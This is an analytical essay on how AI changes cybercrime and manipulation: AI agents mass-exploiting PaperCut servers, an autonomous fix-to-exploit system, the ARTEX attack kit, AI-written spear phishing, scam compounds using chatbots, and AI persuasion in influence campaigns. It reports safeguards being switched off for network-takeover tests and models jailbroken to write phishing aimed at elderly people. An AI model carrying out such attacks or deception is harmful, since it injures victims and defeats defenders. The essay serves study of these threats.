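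PaperCut's customers had about four days between the fix and the first victim, mostly because the attacker hadn't started yet. He worked for less than four hours of that time. The Hindustan Times reports that security researchers using AI built working attacks on the same flaws within a day.

### Broad but shallow

The campaign was much less impressive after the first break-in. GreyNoise counts how far the attacker got:

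| How far the attacker got | Victims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Got into the server | 440 | 100% |
| Collected login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took deeper system secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Controlled the whole network | 12 | 3% |

One reason is that only the first step is the same everywhere. Every unpatched PaperCut server had the same flaw, so code that worked on one would work on most of the others. The networks behind those servers had different owners, settings and old mistakes, so the agents had to find a new way through each one. Ordinary defenses also helped, and at least once a commercial firewall in front of the server stopped the attack.

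The attacker also didn't try very hard. GreyNoise says he left many victims alone for days, and attributes the gaps between break-ins and full control solely to his inaction. When his agents did gain full control, it took them between five and 144 minutes. According to GreyNoise's timeline, they gained full control of eight of the 78 organizations from the first hour, a much higher rate than in the campaign as a whole. The total of 12 is therefore a poor guide to what the agents could have done. If his attention was the limit, he could remove that limit by letting the agents choose which victims to pursue.

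Better models may also help with the later steps. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and officials cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the 3 percent as a lasting limit.

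GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker meant to steal data, demand ransoms or pass his access on to other criminals, though earlier break-ins through PaperCut have led to extortion. The figure of 440 measures only the access he gained, and turning that access into money may be a separate bottleneck.

### Are attackers turning to known flaws?

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking attackers, covers January 2025 to August 2026. It reports that the number of software flaws disclosed each month more than doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited very few of them, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) puts the share at 0.23 percent.

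But the number of exploited flaws rose. The monthly averages appear in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), and subtracting the zero-days from the total gives the n-days:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| N-days, by subtraction | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |

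Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth came from n-days, which account for 60 percent of it in these figures. N-days nearly tripled, while zero-days rose by a little over a third. Zero-days still made up most of the total in 2026.

The 60 percent figure could also easily change, because it rests on small, rounded numbers. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026) reports that Google had earlier counted 90 zero-days for 2025, which makes 7.5 a month instead of 8. With that count, n-days rose from about 3.1 a month to 6.6 and zero-days from 7.5 to 11, so each accounts for half of the growth. Without August 2026, which had 22 zero-days, the monthly zero-day average for that year would be about 9.4. N-days still grew faster with these changes, as Google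 claims, but they may not account for "most of the growth".

Google's figures could understate the harm from known flaws because of how they define and count zero-days. Google's report on 2025 defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited "before a patch was made publicly available". A flaw keeps that label however many attacks follow the patch. The two PaperCut flaws meet the definition, even though the break-ins that GreyNoise counted all came after August 27. The count of zero-days therefore includes some of the worst attacks on published flaws. It also gives every flaw the same weight, whether attackers used it against four servers or 440.

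Even if the shift toward n-days is real, AI may not have caused it. Google says only that "it is possible" attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for discovering zero-days. Disclosures also doubled, which gave attackers far more published flaws to choose from. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* gives a split of 38 percent n-days to 62 percent zero-days for 2021–22, when language models could do very little of this work. The 2026 split is almost identical. The two sets of data may not be fully comparable, but the match makes it hard to treat the 2026 split as evidence of AI's effect.

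The growth in serious exploited flaws is harder to dismiss. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month. A security firm's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure, and five more were within seven. Google doesn't say in these accounts that the six groups used AI.

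### From fix to attack without a person

On November 16, 2026, Google reported the first system it had seen that turned software fixes into attacks without a person involved. Its investigators found the system, called exploit_agent, on a server the operator had left open to the internet. Running around the clock, it compared popular web programs before and after each fix, identified the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it at sites that still ran the old version. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers.

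According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the operator had labeled the system a "pilot" in a settings file, but the server also held data stolen from victims, so the system had been used in real attacks. He seemed mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The published accounts show that someone has automated every step from fix to attack, but they give no number of victims or success rate, so they don't show that the system works well.

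In the invented example, such a system removes the four-day delay that PaperCut's customers had, because nobody has to read the notice, decide that the flaw is worth attacking and find time to do it. One operator can also follow many programs at once, including some that a skilled person would never have bothered with. Carlini and colleagues made the same point about browser extensions with few users.

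Google says the break-ins still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that the change is in speed and scale. It also says the tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces in code that make them easier to catch. The Hindustan Times adds that the models invent details and sometimes targets. After the PHP fix in October, people posted hundreds of supposed attacks that did not work, most likely written with AI. Security teams still had to spend time testing them.

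Criminals who can't build an attack system can download one. ARTEX is a free kit that directs a language model through an attack. Its developer put it online in July 2026 for people who test their clients' security and withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate. According to the Hindustan Times, the FBI said in a November 13 alert that in some intrusions, attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

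The FBI also says the kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns against several targets at once. That would be a change from early 2026, when Lim reported that moderately skilled groups gained the most. The kit's ability to test its own work could explain the change. But the FBI's phrase describes what the kit makes possible, not how skilled the people in these campaigns were.

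### Weaknesses nobody had to publish

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further than Google in a warning on November 24, 2026, summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. It said that attackers with tools like ARTEX were mostly using default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weak points in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than exploiting new or even known flaws. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the agency had recorded several such incidents since September, some of which led to intrusions or disrupted services.

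These weaknesses have no patch window, because there is no published fix to start a race between attackers and defenders. A company may leave a default password on a forgotten server for ten years and stay safe for most of that time because nobody looks, which is how Herley explains why careless people escape harm. The NCSC says AI tools can now find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. It says the change is in how quickly and persistently attackers can work at low cost. Mirai also exploited default passwords at low cost, but an AI agent can try something else when those passwords fail.

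The NCSC's and Google's findings are compatible because they cover different things. Google counted catalogued software flaws, which exclude guessed passwords and careless settings, while the NCSC described incidents that organizations had reported to it. If the NCSC's description is typical, Google's count misses many cheap attacks, and installing fixes faster will not prevent those attacks.

In ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames the underlying problem on "years of technical debt" and a failure to take basic precautions, not on AI. His criticism of the organizations is fair, but it doesn't explain the timing, because the neglect was years old and the NCSC saw these attacks increase only after the free tools appeared. The neglect and the tools were probably both necessary. Organizations can address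 only their own neglect, so it makes sense for the agency to stress that.

### How much of this is due to AI

Attackers had become much faster at exploiting known flaws before AI agents existed. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, tracks the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first observed exploitation. In the figures ProjectDiscovery reproduces, the average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. It reached about minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, meaning that exploitation came before disclosure on average.

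The average can be negative because attackers exploit zero-days before disclosure, and those cases count as negative numbers. If attackers first exploited seven of ten flaws 14 days before disclosure and the other three 10 days after it, the average would be about minus seven days. Owners would still have 10 days to deal with the other three. The average therefore doesn't measure the patch window, because it also falls when zero-days become more common.

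The older figures nevertheless limit how much of the danger can be due to AI. In the invented example with slow owners, 23 percent of machines are still vulnerable on day 63, 89 percent on day 5, and 100 percent at the moment of publication. Most of the possible increase in exposure therefore came before 2024. For slow owners, AI can add little through speed alone, and any large further increase has to come from scale.

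The first to exploit a flaw is often one skilled group with a few chosen targets, though, and most owners need to worry about the mass attack that follows. Mandiant's average doesn't measure how long that mass attack takes to arrive. In the PaperCut case, someone was exploiting the flaws before the fix was released, and this campaign began five days after it. AI could be shortening the delay between first use and mass use without changing that average.

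Nobody has measured the share of attacks that depend on AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says we can assume all attackers use it in some capacity and have benefited. If he is right, there are no attackers without AI to compare them with. In March 2026 Mandiant still didn't consider 2025 "to be the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The best-documented cases also come from careless criminals. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, and Blackpoint, another security company, recovered the PaperCut attacker's files from an exposed folder. Attackers who hide their work better could be using AI more or less than these two.

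Most of the evidence also comes from companies that sell protection. Google's announcement of the November report, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes a Google defense product alongside the findings. GreyNoise sells information about attackers, but its account of the PaperCut campaign is better evidence than a general statement about speed and scale, because it gives times to the second and counts by country, includes the unflattering figure of 12, and describes a campaign that Blackpoint separately observed. The NCSC sells no product, although its job is to persuade organizations to take precautions they have put off.

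Mass exploitation is much older than AI, too. A commentator in Security Magazine says the industry has seen it "for decades" and that only the automated writing of the attack is new. In the PaperCut campaign, once the attack code worked, an ordinary script could have sent it to every vulnerable server, much as Mirai sent passwords to cameras. AI made more difference before and after that step. The agents built an effective attack in an afternoon, then tried to find their way through hundreds of unfamiliar networks, which an ordinary script could not have done. They completed this work for only 12 victims.

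## Personalized fraud and the limits on cashing out

Unlike unpatched servers, people targeted by fraud each respond in their own way. They ask questions, lose interest and change their minds, so long scams have needed large staffs. Language models can now handle much of the conversation. How much this raises losses depends on how much of a scam is conversation and whether the fraudster can keep the money.

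### Where the hours go

A typical scam has five steps: finding people, making first contact, building trust, taking the money and moving it beyond recovery. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of who does this work. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The compounds ran romance-baiting scams, in which a worker poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months before steering the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment.

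In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent made first contact with targets and built trust. The other 13 percent took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

More of the work in email fraud comes at the start. Phishing emails trick the reader into opening a link or giving up a password, and spear phishing does this with a message tailored to one person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves preparing such emails by hand for four people. They took an average of about 23 minutes to research each person and another 10 to write the email. Their automated tool did both for roughly four cents.

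| Step | Human time per victim without AI | What AI did by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Very little for mass messages, 23 minutes for a tailored email | Researched people for a few cents each, in tests |
| First contact | Very little for a pasted script, 10 minutes for a tailored email | Wrote and varied the messages |
| Building trust | Daily messages for weeks or months | Drafted and translated replies for a worker to send |
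| Taking the money | A short stage with a senior specialist | Little, as specialists kept this work |
| Moving the money | Recruiting helpers or running chains of transfers | Little, as specialists kept this work |

The syndicates adopted language models quickly. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onward, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish and translate messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35 percent described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself.

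### Why an implausible letter can pay

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley considers why scammers offer strangers a West African fortune, a story most people find comical, when they could easily invent a better one. The labor of conversation may also explain this choice. Sending the letter costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes labor, and that labor is wasted if the person asks questions for a week and then backs out. A ridiculous letter discourages such people from replying, and those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

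Herley treats the doubters as false positives, like healthy patients whom a medical test wrongly flags as ill. If a share *d* of the population would pay, an attempt costs *C*, and a success brings a net gain of *G*, then approaching everyone is profitable only when

*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*)

Take an invented example in which each success brings in $2,000 before costs. If a conversation costs $20, it pays only if at least 1 in 100 of the people contacted this way succumbs. If it costs $0.20, 1 in 10,000 is enough. (This is the break-even value turned around, with the prize fixed and the chance of success allowed to vary.)

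Suppose the scammer can send one of two letters to the same million people. The implausible letter draws 500 replies, and 50 of those people eventually pay. The plausible one draws 20,000 replies, and 100 pay.

| | Implausible letter | Plausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 20,000 |
| Victims | 50 | 100 |
| Profit at $20 a conversation | $90,000 | loss of $200,000 |
| Profit at $0.20 a conversation | $99,900 | $196,000 |

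When each conversation costs $20, the scammer should send the implausible letter, because it puts off doubters. At $0.20 he no longer needs to put them off, so he should send the plausible letter, and the number of victims doubles. The switch happens at about $5. If Herley is right, cheaper conversations should make scams more believable, even if the scammers could always write well.

Most scammers also have some information about their targets. They can rank people by age, job or anything else they can see, and work down the list until the next group contains too few victims to be profitable. In Herley's model, the stopping point depends almost entirely on *C*/(*dG*), so making attempts ten times cheaper has nearly the same effect as making victims ten times more common.

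Herley calculates that when victims become ten times rarer, the number a scammer finds can fall a thousandfold. A factor of ten comes from there being fewer victims, and a factor of a hundred from the scammer giving up much earlier on the list. By the same reasoning, a tenfold fall in cost could raise the number of victims a hundredfold, but only for a scammer who initially reaches a tiny share of them. In the example of the two letters, a hundredfold fall in cost only doubled the number of victims, because the implausible letter already reached half of them.

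Cheap conversation doesn't remove the need to select targets if a later step in the scam is still expensive. Gressel and colleagues found that romance-baiting workers select constantly. In the first few conversations, they have to learn the target's job, family background and investment experience, and they drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. A model could chat with all of those people at little cost, but the specialist who takes the money has limited time and gains nothing from someone without savings.

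Selecting victims also still seems to be profitable. Herley suggested that people who had fallen for one scam might be good prospects for another that offers to recover their money. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, with estimated losses of $1.4 billion. That is over $130,000 per complaint, although the losses may include money that some victims lost in the original scam.

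### What the phishing experiments measured

Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study is the best-known experiment on AI-written spear phishing. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The share of recipients who clicked on a link was 12 percent for ordinary spam, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that a person had checked.

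The AI and the human experts tied, but each group had about 25 people, so two or three clicks would have changed the result noticeably. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, about a research project broad enough to interest everyone, while the AI tailored each message to its recipient. The experiment therefore didn't compare the AI with an expert who had half an hour for each person.

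Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, made that comparison more directly and with far more people. They sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training:

| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% |
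| Personalized by a person | 24.2% |

The person was a senior security researcher who had the same kind of public information as the AI and spent seven minutes on each of 100 recipients. This person did more than twice as well as the AI. A stronger model might have done better, since the researchers deliberately used models that attackers could run on their own computers.

But the AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, a human writer's seven minutes of work on an email would cost 64 cents, or about $2.60 per click. At the average American wage, each click would cost nearly $17. The researcher also needed more than 11 hours to produce 24 clicks, while the AI's 3,310 emails produced 330. The AI therefore suits an attacker who wants to reach as many people as possible, though an email written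 by hand is still more likely to work on one particular person.

Most phishing emails, however, were never written individually for each recipient. AI-personalized emails drew about two and a half times as many clicks as the generic ones that criminals already send for almost nothing. That gain is substantial, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing a tailored email. The university also let the test emails past its spam filter, which a criminal would have to get through. But the employees knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful.

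*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test of AI-written phishing emails on older people, run with Reuters journalists. They sent 268 emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked on a link, a rate of 11 percent per person and 4.5 percent per email. Five of the nine different emails drew clicks (Carrier Management, 2025). The study shows that AI can write phishing emails that work on some older people. It had no comparison group that received emails written by people, so it does not show that the AI-written emails work better than the phishing emails these people already receive.

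The 12 people whom Heiding and Lermen call "compromised" had only opened a link to a page that explained the study. A scammer would still have needed them to enter a password or send money. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam. He had tried to pay, but his bank declined the transaction.

None of these studies measured how many clicks lead to a loss. Heiding and colleagues needed that number to estimate profits but found no credible figure, so they used one from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6 to 7.9 percent of clicks lead to a sale, with a median of 2.35 percent. They also assumed that each success brings in $136. On these assumptions, an AI email earns between 44 cents and $5.78 on average. This is far more than it costs, so they conclude that automated phishing is profitable under most conditions.

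But their calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as they acknowledge. At the median rate, a criminal needs about 43 clicks for each paying victim. If following up each click took ten minutes, which is a guess, he would work about seven hours to earn $136, or $19 an hour. That is good money for someone on the average Russian wage, but not for an American. The profit would return if a model could also do the follow-up.

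### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model can build trust over a longer period. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually an AI agent. Both followed an agenda that was based on real scam manuals and emphasized emotional support. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

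By the end of the week, the volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner (*p* = 0.007) and had sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. When the AI asked the 22 volunteers to install the app, 46 percent (about ten people) did so, compared with 18 percent (about four) when the human partner asked.

The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and chatted with the volunteers as part of their regular duties. The researchers admit that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, so part of the difference may reflect which app people wanted. And installing a free app on a partner's suggestion is a much smaller step than investing one's savings. The evidence that a model could keep up a friendly relationship for a week is stronger than the evidence that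 it beat people at persuasion.

Compounds still hold thousands of workers, which seems odd if models are this good. The insiders said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for access to a model. This counts against the premise that AI lowers the cost of labor.

A rough calculation suggests the difference may not last. Suppose a scam takes 100 replies a day for two months and the model reads 3,000 tokens before each reply. At 50 cents per million tokens, roughly the median price in early 2026, the conversation costs about $9. At early 2023 prices it would have cost $540. A trafficked worker who costs the compound $500 a month and handles 30 conversations costs about $33 per conversation over the same two months. All the inputs except the token prices are guesses, and an agent that also summarizes its chats and checks its own messages would cost more. But the two costs are close enough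 that a year or two of falling prices could change which is cheaper.

Syndicates could also switch to models for reasons other than price. Gressel and colleagues point out that a syndicate using a model doesn't need a building full of captive workers, which police can raid.

### Getting the money out

Herley, summarizing an argument he developed with Dinei Florêncio, says that the bottleneck in bank fraud is recruiting money mules rather than stealing passwords. A bank can reverse most transfers once somebody notices the fraud, so a thief who sends the money to himself will probably lose it. He needs a mule, who receives the stolen money in their own account and passes it on in a way that can't be reversed. Many mules don't know that they are helping a criminal. Each is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, so the thief has to keep recruiting.

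The low price of stolen passwords was one sign that the accounts were hard to empty. The passwords reportedly sold for a fraction of a penny per dollar in the account, and thieves would have paid far more if they could have taken the money easily.

If a gang steals 1,000 bank passwords a month and recruits 20 money mules, each of whom it can use twice, it can empty 40 accounts. If better phishing emails bring in 100,000 passwords instead, it can still empty only 40. The gang might use the longer list to pick richer accounts, but large transfers are more likely to alert the bank. A model could perhaps help recruit mules too, since recruiting partly involves writing persuasive job offers, but each mule must still be a real person with a real bank account.

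The premise that no other bottleneck immediately takes over therefore looks false for this kind of fraud. The phishing email experiments measured a step that already produced more than criminals could use.

Fraud in which victims send the money themselves avoids part of the problem. The criminal needs no password, and the bank sees its own customer making a payment. If the customer pays in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the transfer. This kind of fraud now dominates the losses that Americans report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses for 2025 include $8.6 billion to investment fraud, $3 billion to business email compromise (in which criminals usually trick a company into paying them) and $2.1 billion to fake technical support. Credit card and check fraud came to only $282 million, although many of those victims probably complain to their bank instead of the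 FBI.

Cryptocurrency has made it easier to collect large sums. CU Times' *new fbi report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026) puts losses involving cryptocurrency at $11.3 billion, more than half of all reported losses. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered over $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. A system based on money mules, each usable for only one or two transfers, probably could not handle that much.

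Little of this is due to AI, because cryptocurrency removed part of the bottleneck before language models were useful to scammers. In 2025, losses involving cryptocurrency rose by 23 percent from $9.2 billion, while total losses rose by 26 percent, so cryptocurrency's share stayed about the same. The main exception was cryptocurrency kiosks, machines where people can exchange cash for cryptocurrency. Losses through them rose from $246 million to $389 million, still a small part of the total.

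Personalized fraud still has limits. Many victims have to get their money out of a bank before they can buy cryptocurrency, and the bank can refuse, as the retired physician's did. Criminals also have to launder what they receive. All the compound insiders who described the final stage stressed that syndicates leave it to senior specialists, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation. This stage requires improvisation when a victim resists, and Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling it even after models take over the earlier conversations.

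In the Myanmar division, about 260 of the 300 staff contacted victims and built their trust, and the other 40 did everything else. If models doubled the number of victims who trusted the scammers, those 40 could handle them only if they had time to spare. But a syndicate that no longer needed 260 people to chat could train some of them as specialists, or concentrate on the richest victims. The shortage of specialists would probably slow the growth in losses for some months but not stop it, whereas the shortage of mules appears to have limited bank fraud for years.

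### What the loss figures show about AI

The FBI's figures for 2025 are the most detailed recent record of what Americans lose online. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts the total at $20.877 billion. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 1,008,597 complaints, up from 859,532 in 2024. About 453,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned fraud, with losses of over $17.7 billion. People over 60 reported losing $7.7 billion. HSToday calls this a 37 percent rise, but AARP, an organization for older Americans, puts the rise at about 60 percent. AARP's figure fits better with the nearly $4.9 billion that Heiding and Lermen cite for 2024.

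The FBI also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. It recorded 22,364 of them (2.2 percent of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3 percent of all losses). In investment fraud, AI-related complaints accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost, or about 7 percent.

This count depends on what victims noticed. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the count covers complaints that referred to AI, and that the FBI thinks it may be too low. A victim may recognize a faked video of a celebrity, but is unlikely to know that a model translated a romance scammer's messages. If the 34 insiders are typical, nearly all romance-baiting now involves AI, and most of it would not appear in the FBI's count. The count could also be too high in places, for instance if it includes people who invested in a fake AI company.

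The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, almost the same as the average of about $39,000 across all fraud complaints. It is twice the average for all complaints, mostly because many complaints aren't about fraud. So the scams that victims recognized as using AI were not unusually costly.

beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarizes a Consumer Federation of America report that tries to account for unreported crimes. The report's total is about seven times the FBI's, as is its $6.3 billion figure for AI-enabled fraud. It therefore appears to scale up the FBI's complaints, along with any errors they contain.

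Even a perfect count of fraud that used AI would not show how much of it would have failed without AI. A scam worker who now polishes his messages with ChatGPT may have been defrauding people successfully for years. Losses could also have risen in 2025 because syndicates grew, more people owned cryptocurrency or more victims reported the crime. The FBI first counted fraud involving AI separately in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

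If cheaper attempts were leading scammers to target many people who had not been worth their time before, the number of victims should rise and the average loss should fall. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17 percent in 2025, but the average loss per complaint also rose, by about 7 percent to $20,700. This looks more like existing scams getting bigger than many small new ones appearing. The figures are weak evidence, though, because someone who loses $150 may well not report it, so small scams could be increasing sharply without showing up clearly in the data.

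## Automated influence campaigns and the limits of attention

A scammer can make a living from a few victims who each lose a lot of money. A political influence campaign usually needs to change many people's minds slightly, so many people have to see its material. Language models make that material almost free to produce, but whether campaigns then achieve more depends on who sees the extra material and how it affects them.

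### Messages, views and changed minds

A simple formula for the effect of a campaign is

effect = messages produced × views per message × change per view

where the change can be in belief or behavior. Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts a week, each post gets 500 views, and one view in 10,000 changes somebody's mind. The campaign changes 50 minds a week. Now a model raises the output to 100,000 posts. If the same audience spends the same time reading, each post gets five views, and the campaign still changes 50 minds. The hundredfold rise in output has achieved nothing.

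Producing messages used to take a lot of labor. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, employed a team of 400 who published almost 1,000 items a week at their peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. If the average item was 1,000 tokens long, a model could write a week's output for about 50 cents at the median price in early 2026, though someone would still have to run the accounts.

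But a shortage of text probably didn't limit the agency. It reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Showing the same 1 percent a hundred times as many posts would probably not have helped much.

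Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

In a study of Covid vaccine stories on Facebook, Jennifer Allen and her co-authors predicted how strongly each of 13,206 widely viewed links would affect readers, then combined the predictions with the number of people who saw each link, according to MIT Sloan. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged skeptical stories. But CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by only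 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged ones lowered it by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. More than 50 million people saw a single Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. These effects are predictions from survey answers, not counts of missed vaccinations, but the difference in views is so large that moderate errors in the predictions wouldn't change the ranking.

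### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, was part of a Russian influence operation. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023 in *Generative propaganda* (2025). Until September 20, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators failed to delete notes the model left in the articles, including one explaining that the article took a cynical tone toward NATO.

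After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier months, which are used for comparison because output had dropped shortly before the change. It also covered crime, guns and international news more heavily. The international news included more articles about Ukraine and Israel, but the increase in coverage of crime and guns remained after the researchers accounted for discussion of those two countries. Their measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. It captures how many topics a typical article mixes, not how much articles differ from one another, but the wider choice of sources also suggests a broader range of coverage.

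The researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that the site published before the switch and ten from afterward. Reading articles from either period made people agree more with the main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

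The number of messages therefore rose by a factor of 2.4, and the change per view stayed about the same. Wack and colleagues did not measure audience size, so nobody can calculate the total change. They also can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

A factor of 2.4 is small compared with the fall in the cost of writing, perhaps because copying other people's articles was already cheap. The operators had relied on sources that already had the slant they wanted. With the model, they could add that slant to an ordinary news story, and this flexibility may have been its main contribution.

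The site's main purpose seems to have been to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Members of Congress and tens of thousands of social media posts repeated that story. Most of the other articles also made the site look like a busy newspaper to someone following a link to the yacht story, so they could help even if hardly anyone read them. The three-factor formula leaves out this effect because it counts each message separately. The survey doesn't test it either, since its questions were about articles and not about how the whole site looked.

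### Tailoring and conversation

If extra text brings in few extra readers, a campaign could still gain by having more effect on each reader. It could, for example, tailor its argument to the reader or let the reader argue back.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested AI-written messages and conversations with AI on 76,977 British adults. Each person talked with one of 19 models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A conversation with the same model moved them about 10 points, or 41 percent more. With the larger GPT-4.5, a conversation moved people 52 percent more than a written message did.

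Personalization added much less. The researchers tried telling the model what the person already thought and why, and training models on people's politics and demographics. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Personalization is far more useful in phishing, where Czybik and colleagues found that it multiplied clicks by about two and a half. A phishing email has to seem relevant to the recipient, whereas an argument about taxes can persuade people the model knows nothing about.

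Models were more persuasive when they gave people more facts, or apparent facts. Those told to concentrate on information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be persuasive. Models were also less accurate when told to concentrate on information. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with that instruction, down from 78 percent with other instructions.

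In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who had trained for the task and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The three rounds on political attitudes produced these results:

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
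|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their small improvement was not statistically significant.

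The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion. Overwhelming someone with evidence is a familiar debating method, and the AI did more of it in the same 14 minutes, so scale can be an advantage even within a single conversation.

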